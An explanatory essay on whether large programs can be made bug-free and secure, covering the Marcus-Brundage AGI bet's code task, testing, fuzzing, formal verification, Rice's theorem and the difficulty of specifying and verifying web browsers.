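# Can software be made fully correct and secure? Bug-free code as a benchmark for people and AI

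## What "bug-free" means and which benchmarks ask for it

A bug, or defect, is a place where a program does something other than what its makers intended. Short programs can be bug-free, but large ones such as web browsers have never come close. How close careful work could bring them is an old question in computer science, and since 2022 it has also been a question about artificial intelligence. One well-known test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the power and flexibility of human intelligence, includes writing thousands of lines of code without a bug.

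The test comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI. In 2022 Elon Musk wrote that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, published the terms after other backers had raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had chosen five tasks, and an AI would have to complete at least three to count as AGI. One was to "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a plain-language description or conversations with a non-expert user. Combining code from existing libraries would not count. Musk did not reply. The article's main criticism of the AI of the time was that it was unreliable, so "reliably" probably matters as much in the criterion as "bug-free" does.

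The task reappeared, in nearly the same words, in a bet that Marcus made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and was much more optimistic about AI progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks, from following the plot of an unfamiliar film to making a Nobel-calibre discovery, with the code task sixth. Brundage was confident enough at the time to accept 10:1 odds. Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice if AI systems can perform eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

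A panel of judges acceptable to both Marcus and Brundage will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost. The judges have broad discretion and can take months if they need to. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. Marcus and Brundage suggest $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks per task as an example of modest cost. For a 10,000-line program, that is $100 of computing per line, which is generous if the money only pays for writing the code. *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an AI rebuilds a whole program without seeing the original source code. According to Clark (2026), one model did this for $251 on a program that the benchmark's makers thought would take a person two to seventeen weeks. At that cost, most of the $1 million would be left for checking the code.

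Marcus and Brundage gave no number for "reliably" in the code task. They did give one for the tenth task, which is to turn mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can verify. After a mathematician, Daniel Litt, raised concerns about how that challenge was set up, they added that success would mean 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. For the code task, they did not specify how many programs an AI must write, of what kind, or who would look for the bugs and for how long.

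As soon as the criterion appeared, readers raised the more basic objection that humans might not be able to meet it either. One commenter on Marcus's 2022 post asked whether the AI had to produce the code in one go, without testing and fixing it along the way, because no human alive could do that. Another thought that "possibly some extreme savant" might. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made the same point about people in general. Marcus and Brundage describe their ten tasks as four that one might expect of ordinary adults, two at the level of human experts and four at the limits of the most proficient people. If the list runs in that order, the code task is one of the two for experts. But if no expert can do it, an AI's failure doesn't show that it is worse than a human programmer. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar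 complaint about the whole list, saying that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

Manifold, a site where users trade on the answers to questions, has a revised version of the criterion. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* calls the term "bug-free" silly and untestable, and replaces it with a comparison to human work. The AI passes if it writes a program of at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human implementation would have. It may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit several times, roughly as a hired consultant would. It may also use libraries about as often as human programmers do, because the question's creator could not tell what Marcus's rule against gluing was meant to exclude. The standard is a typical programmer at a large technology company, and an AI would still pass if it could write a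 website or a data-structure library but not "highly secure code". The creator judges by impression how many small bugs add up to one serious bug.

The question can be answered with these changes, but it no longer covers security, which is most of what people worry about in a browser.

### The basic terms, in one small function

Suppose a program receives messages over a network. Each message starts with a length field, two bytes b₁ and b₂ that give the number of bytes of text to follow, n = 256·b₁ + b₂, which ranges from 0 to 65,535. A short function reads the field and returns the text. Let k be the number of bytes that actually arrived.

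A specification is a precise statement of what a program must and must not do. For this function it could read as follows:

- If k ≥ 2 and n ≤ k − 2, return the n bytes that follow the length field.
- In every other case, return an error.
- Never read a byte outside the message.

Suppose two programmers each make one mistake. Alice's function treats a length of zero as an error, although the specification calls for an empty text. This bug will annoy a user who sends an empty message, but nobody can do much harm with it.

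Bob forgets to compare n with k − 2. An attacker sends him five bytes: a length field set to 65,535, then only three bytes of text. Bob's function returns the three bytes along with the 65,532 bytes that follow them in memory, and another user's password may be among them. This is a vulnerability, a bug that an attacker can use to break a security rule, in this case that one user must not see another's data. Bob's function also lacks memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory it should not. A sandbox is a barrier that limits what a compromised part of a program can reach. If Bob's function ran in a sandbox with no passwords inside, the same mistake would leak much less.

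Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its output with the correct output. If a tester sends "hello" with a length of 5, both functions pass. Testing requires an oracle, which is a way to tell whether an observed behaviour is wrong. For "hello", the oracle is the tester's own knowledge of the answer.

Fuzzing is testing a program automatically with many generated inputs and watching for failures. Someone first writes a fuzz target, a small program that passes the inputs to one part of a library, here the function that reads messages. The fuzzer will eventually, probably within seconds, produce a length larger than the message, and a memory checker will flag Bob's mistake. The checker is an oracle that works without any specification, because reading outside the message is wrong whatever the program is for. Fuzzing could miss Alice's mistake for years, because an error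 message in reply to an odd input looks like normal behaviour, and the fuzzer can't tell that this input should have received a different reply.

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. For this function, the theorem would cover every possible message, and neither Alice nor Bob could prove it for their code. People write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks every step.

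The proof still depends on things nobody has proved, such as the specification, the model of how the machine behaves and the proof checker itself. Everything that must be right for the proof to hold in practice is called the trusted computing base. Suppose the senders of these messages put the two length bytes in the opposite order from the specification. A sender who means 5 transmits the bytes 5 and 0, and the function reads 256·5 + 0 = 1,280. The program would misread the length of almost every message, even though the proof is valid.

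### Why correctness and security differ

A program is correct if it meets its specification, and secure if its security rules hold against someone trying to break them. Alice's function shows that a program can be incorrect without being insecure in any way that matters.

A program can also meet its specification and still have a bug. For example, the specification might require the program to reserve n bytes of memory for the text as soon as the length field arrives. An attacker could then open 100,000 connections, claim 65,535 bytes on each and send nothing more. That would tie up about 6.5 gigabytes, enough to lock other users out of a modest server. Every line of the code meets the specification, but this is still a bug, because a bug is defined by what people meant and the makers didn't mean the server to stop working. Nobody wrote that requirement down, though, and a proof of correctness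 can only check the code against the written specification, so it would succeed despite the bug.

The two also differ in which inputs count. An honest sender may never transmit a false length, so Bob's program could run for ten years without a complaint. An attacker can send a false length every time. A program's failure rate in everyday use is a fair measure of how well it serves its users, but it is close to useless for judging how well it would withstand an attack.

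### Three standards, and what each would ask of a judge

The debate over Marcus's criterion mixes up three different standards:

- zero bugs;
- no exploitable bugs, meaning no vulnerabilities;
- fewer bugs than the human baseline, which is the reliability that skilled people reach on the same task with stated time and tools.

A program with no bugs has no exploitable ones, but a program with fewer bugs than any human-written version may still contain one that lets an attacker in. A program that no attacker can break may also have many small bugs that annoy its users.

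Taken literally, Marcus's wording requires zero bugs. A judge can easily fail a program, since one confirmed bug is enough. To pass it, the judge would need a complete specification, plus either a proof or a test of every possible input. Under Marcus's terms, the specification is the harder of these to get, because the AI starts from ordinary language or a conversation with a non-expert. A client who asks for "a program that reads messages" has probably never thought about empty ones. Two fair-minded judges could then disagree about whether Alice's function has a bug, and testing would not settle it.

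To judge "no exploitable bugs", the judge can do without most of the specification, but needs a list of security rules and a description of the attacker, covering what the attacker can send, what access they start with and how much they can spend. The judge then needs either a proof that the rules hold or a search by skilled people with a fixed budget. A search that finds nothing is some evidence of security but not a guarantee, because another team or more time might turn up a bug. Sorting harmful bugs from harmless ones also takes skill. For example, whether Bob's mistake leaks a password depends on what else the program keeps in memory.

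The human baseline, which the Manifold author chose, is the easiest of the three standards to meet but takes the most work to set up. The judge has to get people to write the same program with comparable time and tools, then look equally hard for bugs in both versions. Equal effort matters because the usual measure, defect density, is the number of known bugs per thousand lines of code, and it goes up when people look harder. If testers spend a week on the AI's program and a day on the human one, the AI's may well show a higher density even if the two are equally good. The judge also has to decide how to weigh small bugs against serious ones, and needs enough trials to rule out luck. This standard can be much looser than zero bugs. If the human version of a 10,000-line program has one known bug per thousand lines, or ten in total, an AI version with nine known bugs passes, though it would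 fail the zero-bug standard.

Newer coding benchmarks don't use the word "bug-free". Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) scores code against criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for deciding whether to accept a change into their projects. That standard is much closer to a human baseline than to zero bugs, and Cognition sells an AI programmer. In the benchmark that O'Connell describes, the original program can serve as the specification. This removes most of the arguments about what the client meant, though the new program presumably has to copy the old one's bugs too.

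### Where the bet and the forecasts stand in late 2026

The judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet have published no ruling on the code task, and the deadline is still a year away. The assessments so far come mostly from Marcus, a party to the bet. In his review of 2025, he wrote that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any". *2025 in AI predictions*, an independent scoring of the year's forecasts, also concluded that no system had managed four, but said that AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

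OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said he would like to see it tried on the ten tasks, since as far as he knew no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. Within days Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, declared that AGI had arrived, and Marcus pointed to the ten tasks in reply. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, used the list as the stricter test and quoted the economist Basil Halperin, who said that by that standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin's evidence was that an earlier model had needed three hours of supervision to move some playlists, which has little to do with bug-free code.

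None of these people reported a trial of the code task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with a long list of proposed tests, noted that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the abilities those tests cover. So Marcus's statement probably means that no one has shown him a success. The judges, however, must decide what is feasible at a given cost, whether or not anyone has done it. Brundage does not seem to have commented publicly on the code task this year.

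The available forecasts are older than any of this. The Manifold market stood at 80% in July 2025. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus keeps Marcus's wording and asks whether an AI will reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030. Forecasters put it at 88% in October 2024. It had reached 95% by September 2025, according to the list of similar questions beside LordNPython's *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023), a Metaculus question about much longer programs. The question with the stricter wording got the higher odds, which is strange. The two sites have different users and may have different detailed rules, but a likely explanation is that hardly anyone on Metaculus took "bug-free" literally.

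Forecasters were much less hopeful about the bet as a whole. In January 2025 the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The two views are compatible because Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and the ten include producing prize-worthy books, screenplays and scientific discoveries. He could win without the code task, or lose even if an AI writes flawless code.

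## What logic says about proving programs correct

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no tool can correctly report, for every program and every input, whether the program will finish or run forever. This result is known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

If someone had the tool, H, they could write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. D then does the opposite, running forever if H returns "halts" and stopping if H returns "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H returns for D, so H is wrong whichever answer it returns.

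Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the undecidability of halting to other properties of a program's behaviour. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "if", which is easy to check.

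The proof turns any such method into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose a company sells a checker that decides whether any given program meets the specification of the message-reading function in the previous section. To find out whether some program a halts on an input i, write a new program t that does two things:

1. Simulate a on i and throw away the result.
2. Read the message and return what a correct function would return.

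If a halts on i, then t gets to step 2 and meets the specification. If a runs forever, t never returns anything and fails. The checker's verdict on t would therefore show whether a halts. No tool can determine that for every program, so the checker cannot exist. A program that never answers can still obey some rules, such as the rule against reading outside the message. For those, step 2 is written to break the rule, and the verdict again shows whether a halts.

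### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. People can still prove particular programs correct, and Rice wrote that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions". McCarthy (1989) says in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Turing proved a small program correct in the late 1940s.

In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM, 1979), W. D. Maurer, a computer scientist who worked on verification, described a program that sorts 100 numbers by comparing neighbours. It starts at position I = 1. If the numbers at I and I + 1 are in order, it adds 1 to I. If not, it swaps them and subtracts 1 from I, or adds 1 if I is already 1. It stops when I reaches 100. Because I can go down as well as up, it isn't obvious that the program ever stops.

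Let U be the number of pairs, anywhere in the list, that are out of order. Maurer looked at the quantity 2U − I + 99:

- With no swap, I goes up by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap and a move to the left, U and I both fall by 1, so the quantity falls by 1.
- With a swap at the start and a move to the right, U falls by 1 and I goes up by 1, so the quantity falls by 3.

While the program runs, I is at most 99 and U is at least 0, so the quantity is never negative. It starts at 9,998 at most. A whole number can't fall forever without going below zero, so the program halts.

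Programmers can make such proofs easier by planning for them, for example by using only loops with a fixed limit. They can also attach a proof to the program and use a checker that rejects any program without a valid one. This doesn't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker only checks the proof it is given and will reject some correct programs for which programmers couldn't find a proof.

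Strictly speaking, the theorem is about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so one could in principle run a program until it stops or repeats a state. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number with 2,467 digits.

The limit applies to people and AI systems alike. An AI system is a program, so it cannot be the general method that Rice ruled out. No person can always produce a machine-checkable proof that a program is correct or that it isn't. If someone could, a computer could find the same proof by listing all possible proofs in order of length and checking each one, which would be a general method. In any one formal system, the best mathematician, the best AI and this blind search can all prove the same programs correct if they have unlimited time, but skill makes an enormous difference when time is limited.

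### The gap between a specification and what people want

Suppose a client wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, but the specification requires only that no number in the output is larger than the one after it. A function that always returns an empty list is useless to the client, but we can prove in one line that it meets the specification, because an empty list contains no numbers that could be out of order.

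The specification also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which is easy to get slightly wrong. Suppose the input is 3, 1, 3:

- If the two lists must have the same length, the function may return 0, 0, 0.
- If every number in each list must appear in the other, it may return 1, 3.
- If both conditions apply, it may still return 1, 1, 3.

A correct specification requires every value to occur exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Together with the ordering condition, this leaves 1, 3, 3 as the only possible output.

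The client may still want more than the specification requires. If the function sorts bank transactions by date, she may expect those from the same day to stay in their original order. She certainly expects it to finish in a reasonable time, but a function that tries every possible ordering until it finds the right one also meets the specification. For 20 different numbers, there are about 2.4 billion billion orderings.

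Maurer distinguished program correctness, which is whether a program meets its specification, from specification correctness, which is whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only program correctness can be proved, because "we have no way of proving what users want". He expected the bugs in verified programs to be like a program sending out a cheque for $0.00 because nobody specified that it shouldn't. In his experience, specification bugs were usually more common than program bugs.

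Another letter-writer, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations that supports the same conclusion. Their staff spent 17% of their software maintenance and enhancement time on emergency fixes and routine debugging, and 40% on enhancements for users. This is only indirect evidence, since users also ask for changes when their needs change.

A specification for sorting is shorter than the program because it leaves out how to sort. Business software may have no such short description. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), an attack on program verification, cites the French national railway's payroll, which had more than 3,000 pay rates. A specification of that payroll has to list the rates, and whoever writes the list can make the same mistakes as a programmer. In this respect, a web browser is more like the payroll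 than like sorting.

People can narrow the gap by testing the specification itself. In *QED at Large*, a survey of machine-checked proofs about software, Ringer, Sergey and colleagues (2020) work through a program that decides whether a text fits a pattern. They suggest proving that the formal definition gives the expected answer in cases where people already know it, such as that "aaab" fits the pattern "any number of a's, then a b". They then connect their program to a separately written mathematical theory of the same patterns. A mistake would have to be in both definitions to go unnoticed, which is less likely but still possible.

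### Why secrecy is harder to prove than correctness

Some security rules apply to one run of a program at a time. When Bob's function in the previous section reads past the end of a message, a record of that run is enough to show the fault. Confidentiality is harder because it depends on how different runs compare.

Suppose a login page checks a guess against an eight-letter password one letter at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It gives the right answer in every run, but comparing runs reveals a leak that no single run shows, because a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail than one with the wrong first letter. An attacker who can time the replies can therefore find the password letter by letter, in at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

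Confidentiality usually means that if two runs of a program have the same public inputs but different secrets, an attacker observes the same thing in both. (A login page needs an exception, since it has to reveal whether the guess was right.) Let R be the set of all runs a program can have. An ordinary property is a set P of acceptable runs, and the program has the property if R ⊆ P, meaning that each run is acceptable by itself. A hyperproperty is a collection H of acceptable sets of runs, and the program has it if R ∈ H. Confidentiality is a hyperproperty because it depends on comparing runs.

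This is a problem for refinement, a common way to build verified programs. Developers start with a loose description and fill in details, proving at each step that the new version does only what the old one allowed, so the new set of runs R′ is a subset of R. If R ⊆ P, then R′ ⊆ P, so every ordinary property still holds, but R ∈ H does not imply R′ ∈ H.

For example, a specification might require every reply to be 64 bytes long and let the program fill the unused space with anything. Under this specification, any filling is possible whatever the secrets are, so the filling reveals nothing about them. A programmer then saves time by leaving old memory contents in that space. The refinement is correct because the specification allows every one of these replies, but some of them contain a password.

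Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, can do similar damage. A programmer might overwrite a password with zeros after using it. The compiler may detect that nothing reads the zeros and delete the instruction that writes them. The program's output is unchanged, so a proof that the compiler preserves the program's meaning still holds, but the password stays in memory. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (Böhme, 2024) describes work by D'Silva and colleagues, who identified several compiler steps that have correctness proofs but can still leak secrets or remove security code.

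People can prove hyperproperties too. One method is to place two copies of the program side by side, give them the same public inputs and different secrets, and prove that their outputs always match, which is an ordinary property of the combined program. The proof covers only what the attacker can observe in the model. If the model leaves out time, someone could prove that the login page reveals nothing beyond the permitted answer, even though an attacker could learn more by timing it.

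### The dispute over what a proof is worth

In 1979 De Millo and colleagues argued that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main reason was that mathematicians don't trust a proof until colleagues have read it, retold it in their own terms and used the result elsewhere, finding mistakes along the way. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before anyone found the fatal flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group had announced contradictory results, exchanged proofs, and been unable to find the mistake in either. De Millo and colleagues argued that a program's proof never goes through this process because it is so long and dull that nobody will read it.

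They also doubted that proofs could scale. Changing one line can break a program, so they saw no reason to think that a proof would still hold after a small change, or that many small proofs would combine into a big one.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, replied that he didn't believe a general election should decide whether a theorem was correct. He compared a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code that compilers produce, either. People trust the compiler, and they could come to trust a proof checker in the same way. On scale, he wrote that a main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, each relying only on what the other parts guarantee. Most of these proofs can stay the same after a small change to the program.

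He also recalled being a mile down the interstate when he realised that, for the sorting program, he should count all the out-of-order pairs. He drove back to tell his colleague. De Millo and colleagues answered that he cared because the program was short and elegant, and they doubted he would drive back for the report-writing code in someone's accounting package.

They were probably right about that, but it matters less when a small, well-tested program checks every step, because people then need to read only the theorem and its assumptions. *Social processes, program verification and all that* (Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan, 2009) accepts that proving and programming are social activities and argues that formal verification can support them. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever print "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. They were wrong about this, as Ringer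 and colleagues describe machine-checked proofs for a C compiler and an operating-system kernel. In *A Polemical Overreach*, Lipton (2019) recalls that the editor of a collection of classic computer science papers passed on a colleague's complaint that the 1979 paper went too far.

Their point about specifications, that the step from an informal wish to a formal requirement must itself be informal, has held up better. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, developed a similar idea in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). He asked whether we could sleep more easily if a set of new computer systems were all proven correct, and answered no. Designers first model the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof connects the program to the model, but it can't show that the model fits the world. Ladkin, a computer scientist who quotes the passage, considers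 this a drastic conclusion about verification. It does seem too strong if it means that proofs add no safety, since a program that fails even in its own model is worse than one that fails only where the model is wrong.

The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) concluded in *Program Verification* that a completely reliable guarantee of how a program will perform "is not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about algorithms, which are abstract, but that a program is part of a physical system, whose behavior people can learn only from experience.

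Ten verification researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), a letter in Communications of the ACM. They said that nobody in their field claimed an absolute guarantee and that people had already applied formal methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra, two founders of the field, had claimed such a guarantee. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but does not apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but is not conclusive.

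In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise saw verification as applied mathematics, like predicting an orbit. Its theorems are about a model, and they are as useful as the model is accurate. Barwise thought that models of computers were unusually good, and worried more about models of users and surroundings. He also quoted Hoare's statement that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by deduction. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's words "in any given environment", which make the claim conditional and much easier to defend.

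Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides disagreed less than their letters suggest. A purely logical version of his claim is also easy to refute. In the mailing-list post *Fetzer*, Ladkin (2019) notes that any program meets a specification logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. But that proof would make nobody feel safer. In practice, a proof's usefulness depends on how strong the specification is and how likely its assumptions are to hold.

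### Can anyone show that a system has no security flaws?

Böhme, a security researcher, goes further and argues that people must assume that "exploitable security flaws exist in any sufficiently large software system". The nine obstacles he lists to showing that a system has no such flaws fall into three groups.

One group concerns the security rules. People may not know in advance which rules they need. In 2018 Google gave Android phones a tool for cropping images, and in 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part stayed in the file, so someone who cropped a card number out of a picture might still have sent the number. Nobody had thought to require that cropping delete the removed part. Known rules can also be hard to put into exact terms, and formal statements are hard to read. A leading researcher needed a week with one kernel's correctness proof before he could lecture on it.

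The obstacles to reasoning about programs include Rice's theorem, the limits of testing, and gaps between a model and the real machine. Attackers have broken systems with security proofs by violating the proofs' assumptions. The last group of obstacles involves people. Everyone has to trust some tool they haven't checked, security competes with speed and cost, and a system may look secure only because nobody has had a reason to attack it.

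These are good reasons not to be certain that a large system is secure, but they are weaker evidence that every large system has a flaw. Böhme's examples are mostly failures, so they can't show how often systems succeed. He also doesn't say how large a system must be to count as "sufficiently large". If a verified program survives for years, one can always reply that it was too small or that nobody tried hard enough to break it, so it is difficult to say what would count against the claim. Rice's theorem adds little support, because it leaves open whether people can prove a particular program secure.

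Program size matters mainly for a statistical reason. Suppose each thousand lines of code independently has a 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. A 10,000-line program then has a 90% chance of having none, while a 10-million-line program has practically no chance. Böhme's conclusion would be right for the larger program, but it depends on the 1% figure, which can't be derived from logic. A proof can also lower that figure for the whole program at once. For example, a proof of memory safety rules out one kind of flaw in all 10 million lines, as long as its assumptions hold.

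Böhme accepts much of this. He counts the verified kernel and compiler among the most secure systems ever built, and writes that a proof "inherently excludes large classes of security flaws". His claim is most useful as advice to defenders, who lose more by wrongly trusting a system than by wrongly doubting it. It matters less for a judge who has fixed the security rules and the attacker's powers in advance. An attack that breaks an unwritten rule would still harm users, but it would not make the program fail the judge's test.

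Böhme's remedy is to keep attacking systems after the proof is finished. When an attack succeeds, the defenders work out which rule was missing or which assumption was false, correct it, fix the program and prove it again. He suggests that this could replace the social process that De Millo and colleagues thought verification lacked. The cycle ends when attackers find nothing more, which is more reassuring the more thoroughly they searched.

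## Why a web browser is hard to specify and verify

A web browser downloads pages and programs from strangers and runs the programs immediately, so it has to be secure as well as correct. It is also one of the largest pieces of software that most people use.

### The parts of a browser and their specifications

To show a page, a browser fetches it over the network, turns its text into a tree of elements, works out where everything goes on the screen, runs the page's scripts and decodes its pictures and video. Some of these tasks have specifications that a proof could use with little change, while others have barely any specification.

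Networking is well specified. The standards define the messages in detail, and researchers made formal models of TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, while its designers were still working on it. According to Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, this work helped reveal that an attacker could impersonate a client in one draft. Code that implements a good standard can still contain mistakes. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a post from May 2026, lists a bug in which a malicious address-lookup server could make Firefox read past the end of a buffer, the same kind of mistake as Bob's.

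Parsing is also well specified. The HTML Standard, which defines the language of web pages, contains a parsing algorithm that covers every possible text, even badly broken text. Programmers could copy the algorithm into a proof assistant nearly step by step, but they would have to update the copy as the standard changes. An August 2026 issue of W3C's *Weekly github digest (HTML specs)* lists a report that the parser needs to run extra steps when it changes a piece of text.

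Layout is harder. The browser combines the page with its style rules, written in a language called CSS, and calculates the position and size of each element. The standards describe this mostly in prose and sometimes leave the result open. For example, CSS 2.1 lets browser makers choose their own algorithm for the column widths of ordinary tables, even if the same table then looks different in different browsers.

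The JavaScript standard defines each operation as a series of numbered steps, and WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled programs, has a full mathematical definition. These define what a script should compute, but not the optimizations that engines use to run it fast. Scripts also call on the rest of the browser through many interfaces, such as WebGPU, which gives pages access to the graphics chip. The rules for these interfaces are often only partly formal. In *Dynamic Conformance Testing of WebGPU Through Specification-Driven Mutation*, Samdaliri, Yao and Jayarajah (2026) generated tests for WebGPU. They took the form of each call from machine-readable definitions, but had to extract the rules about command order and object lifetimes from English text.

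Standards for image and video formats define quite precisely what a valid file should look like when decoded. But attackers usually send invalid files, for which the main requirement is that the decoder stays within its own memory. That requirement can be stated without a specification of the format.

Finally, browsers divide their work among processes, which are running programs that the operating system keeps apart. A content process handles a site's pages inside a sandbox, and a parent process with more privileges opens files and windows on its behalf. No public standard covers this division, so developers have to decide which requests the parent should refuse, and they can miss one. In Firefox, a content process could have the parent decode any image as desktop wallpaper. This was harmless by itself, but an attacker who had taken over the content process and knew of a bug in the image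 decoder could have used it to escape the sandbox.

### Size and rate of change

Open Hub, which analyses open-source code, counted 32.7 million lines of code in Firefox in November 2025, excluding comments and blank lines. About 11.7 million of these are JavaScript and HTML, and many of those are probably tests. The C++, C and Rust come to 15.6 million lines, more than 1,500 times the length of the program in Marcus's bet. A Strange Attractor puts Chrome at about 50 million lines. Chrome also depends on more than 2,300 components from other projects, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026).

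The code also changes constantly. By Open Hub's count, 1,652 people made 74,486 changes to Firefox in the year to November 2026, or about 200 a day. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, had 175,068 changes in the year to July 2026, or about 480 a day.

A Strange Attractor estimates that the effort of proving a program correct grows with the square of its length. Its reference point is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines that took 20 person-years to prove correct. By this rule, proving a program of n lines takes 20 × (n / 10,000)² person-years, or 500 million person-years for Chrome.

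That number is a crude extrapolation from the effort spent on one project to a program 5,000 times as long. If developers could divide Chrome into 5,000 pieces of 10,000 lines, each with a clear specification and no dependence on the others' internals, the same rule would give 100,000 person-years. At the speed of human provers, that is still 37 years of full-time work for everyone who contributed to Chromium in the past year. AI has greatly reduced the work of producing proofs, but someone still needs to work out which properties to prove.

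### Changing standards and pages that rely on mistakes

The HTML Standard is written in English. WHATWG, a group that the big browser makers run, maintains it as a "living standard", which its editors update continuously instead of publishing numbered versions. Its source file is so long that GitHub's tool for showing who last changed each line can't handle it. From January 2022 to December 2024 the editors made 748 changes, about 250 a year, and 1,957 reported issues were still open at the end, according to RepositoryStats' *whatwg / html* (2024). The pace was about the same in April 2026, when Star History's *whatwg/html* (2026) showed five updates in a week.

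Verifiers could handle the changes by using the standard as it stood on a particular day. A harder problem is that browsers sometimes don't behave as the standard describes. In January 2026 someone reported that the standard's steps for reactivating a page don't match what browsers do, because the page isn't always marked as visible (listed in W3C's digest). A browser proven to follow the standard would then behave differently from the browsers that web developers had tested their pages on.

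When this happens, the editors often change the text to fit the browsers. Users expect old pages to keep working, including pages that work only because browsers have all made the same mistake for years. According to WHATWG's FAQ, features are very hard to remove because browser makers don't want to break pages. The real specification therefore includes a requirement that existing pages still work. Nobody can write this requirement down exactly, because nobody has a list of all the pages or of what each one relies on.

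A browser that keeps old features also keeps their bugs. One of the Firefox bugs in Mozilla's post had been in the XSLT code for 20 years. XSLT is a language for converting documents, and few sites still use it.

### Code that the browser writes while it runs

JavaScript engines start by interpreting a script and recording the types of values it uses. Suppose a function has added two small whole numbers 200 times. A just-in-time (JIT) compiler then writes machine code that first checks that both values are small whole numbers and then adds them quickly. If this check, called a guard, fails, the engine goes back to the interpreter. To save more time, the compiler leaves out guards that its analysis shows to be unnecessary.

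If the compiler's analysis is wrong, the machine code may treat an attacker-chosen number as a memory address. The compiler generates this code only after the script arrives, so a proof has to cover all the machine code it could generate. Rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language doesn't solve this, because the language's rules don't apply to the generated code.

*SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) cites figures showing that every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that handles web pages. Of these exploits, 60% used bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Historically, about half of the exploited bugs in that engine have been in one of its compilers.

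Ebner also showed that a whole engine of this kind can be verified, at least if it is small. In four weeks, AI agents working under his guidance wrote a JavaScript engine with a JIT compiler in about 6,500 lines of C, along with 485,000 lines of proof in Lean. The main theorem is that the program never crashes, whatever script it receives. It never runs an illegal instruction, accesses memory without permission or makes a malformed request to the operating system. The theorem is about the finished machine code, so the C compiler isn't part of the trusted computing base.

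The theorem covers safety but not correctness, so an engine that computed 2 + 2 as 5 could also satisfy it. By itself, it doesn't even rule out writing to the wrong object, as long as the program is allowed to change that memory. Ebner says the proof's internal steps do rule out the kinds of corruption that attackers rely on. The engine supports only part of JavaScript, without exceptions or closures (functions that keep access to variables from where they were created), and has no web page to control. An earlier project called Icarus verified one part of the engine Firefox uses, the short pieces of code that speed up repeated operations such as looking up a property.

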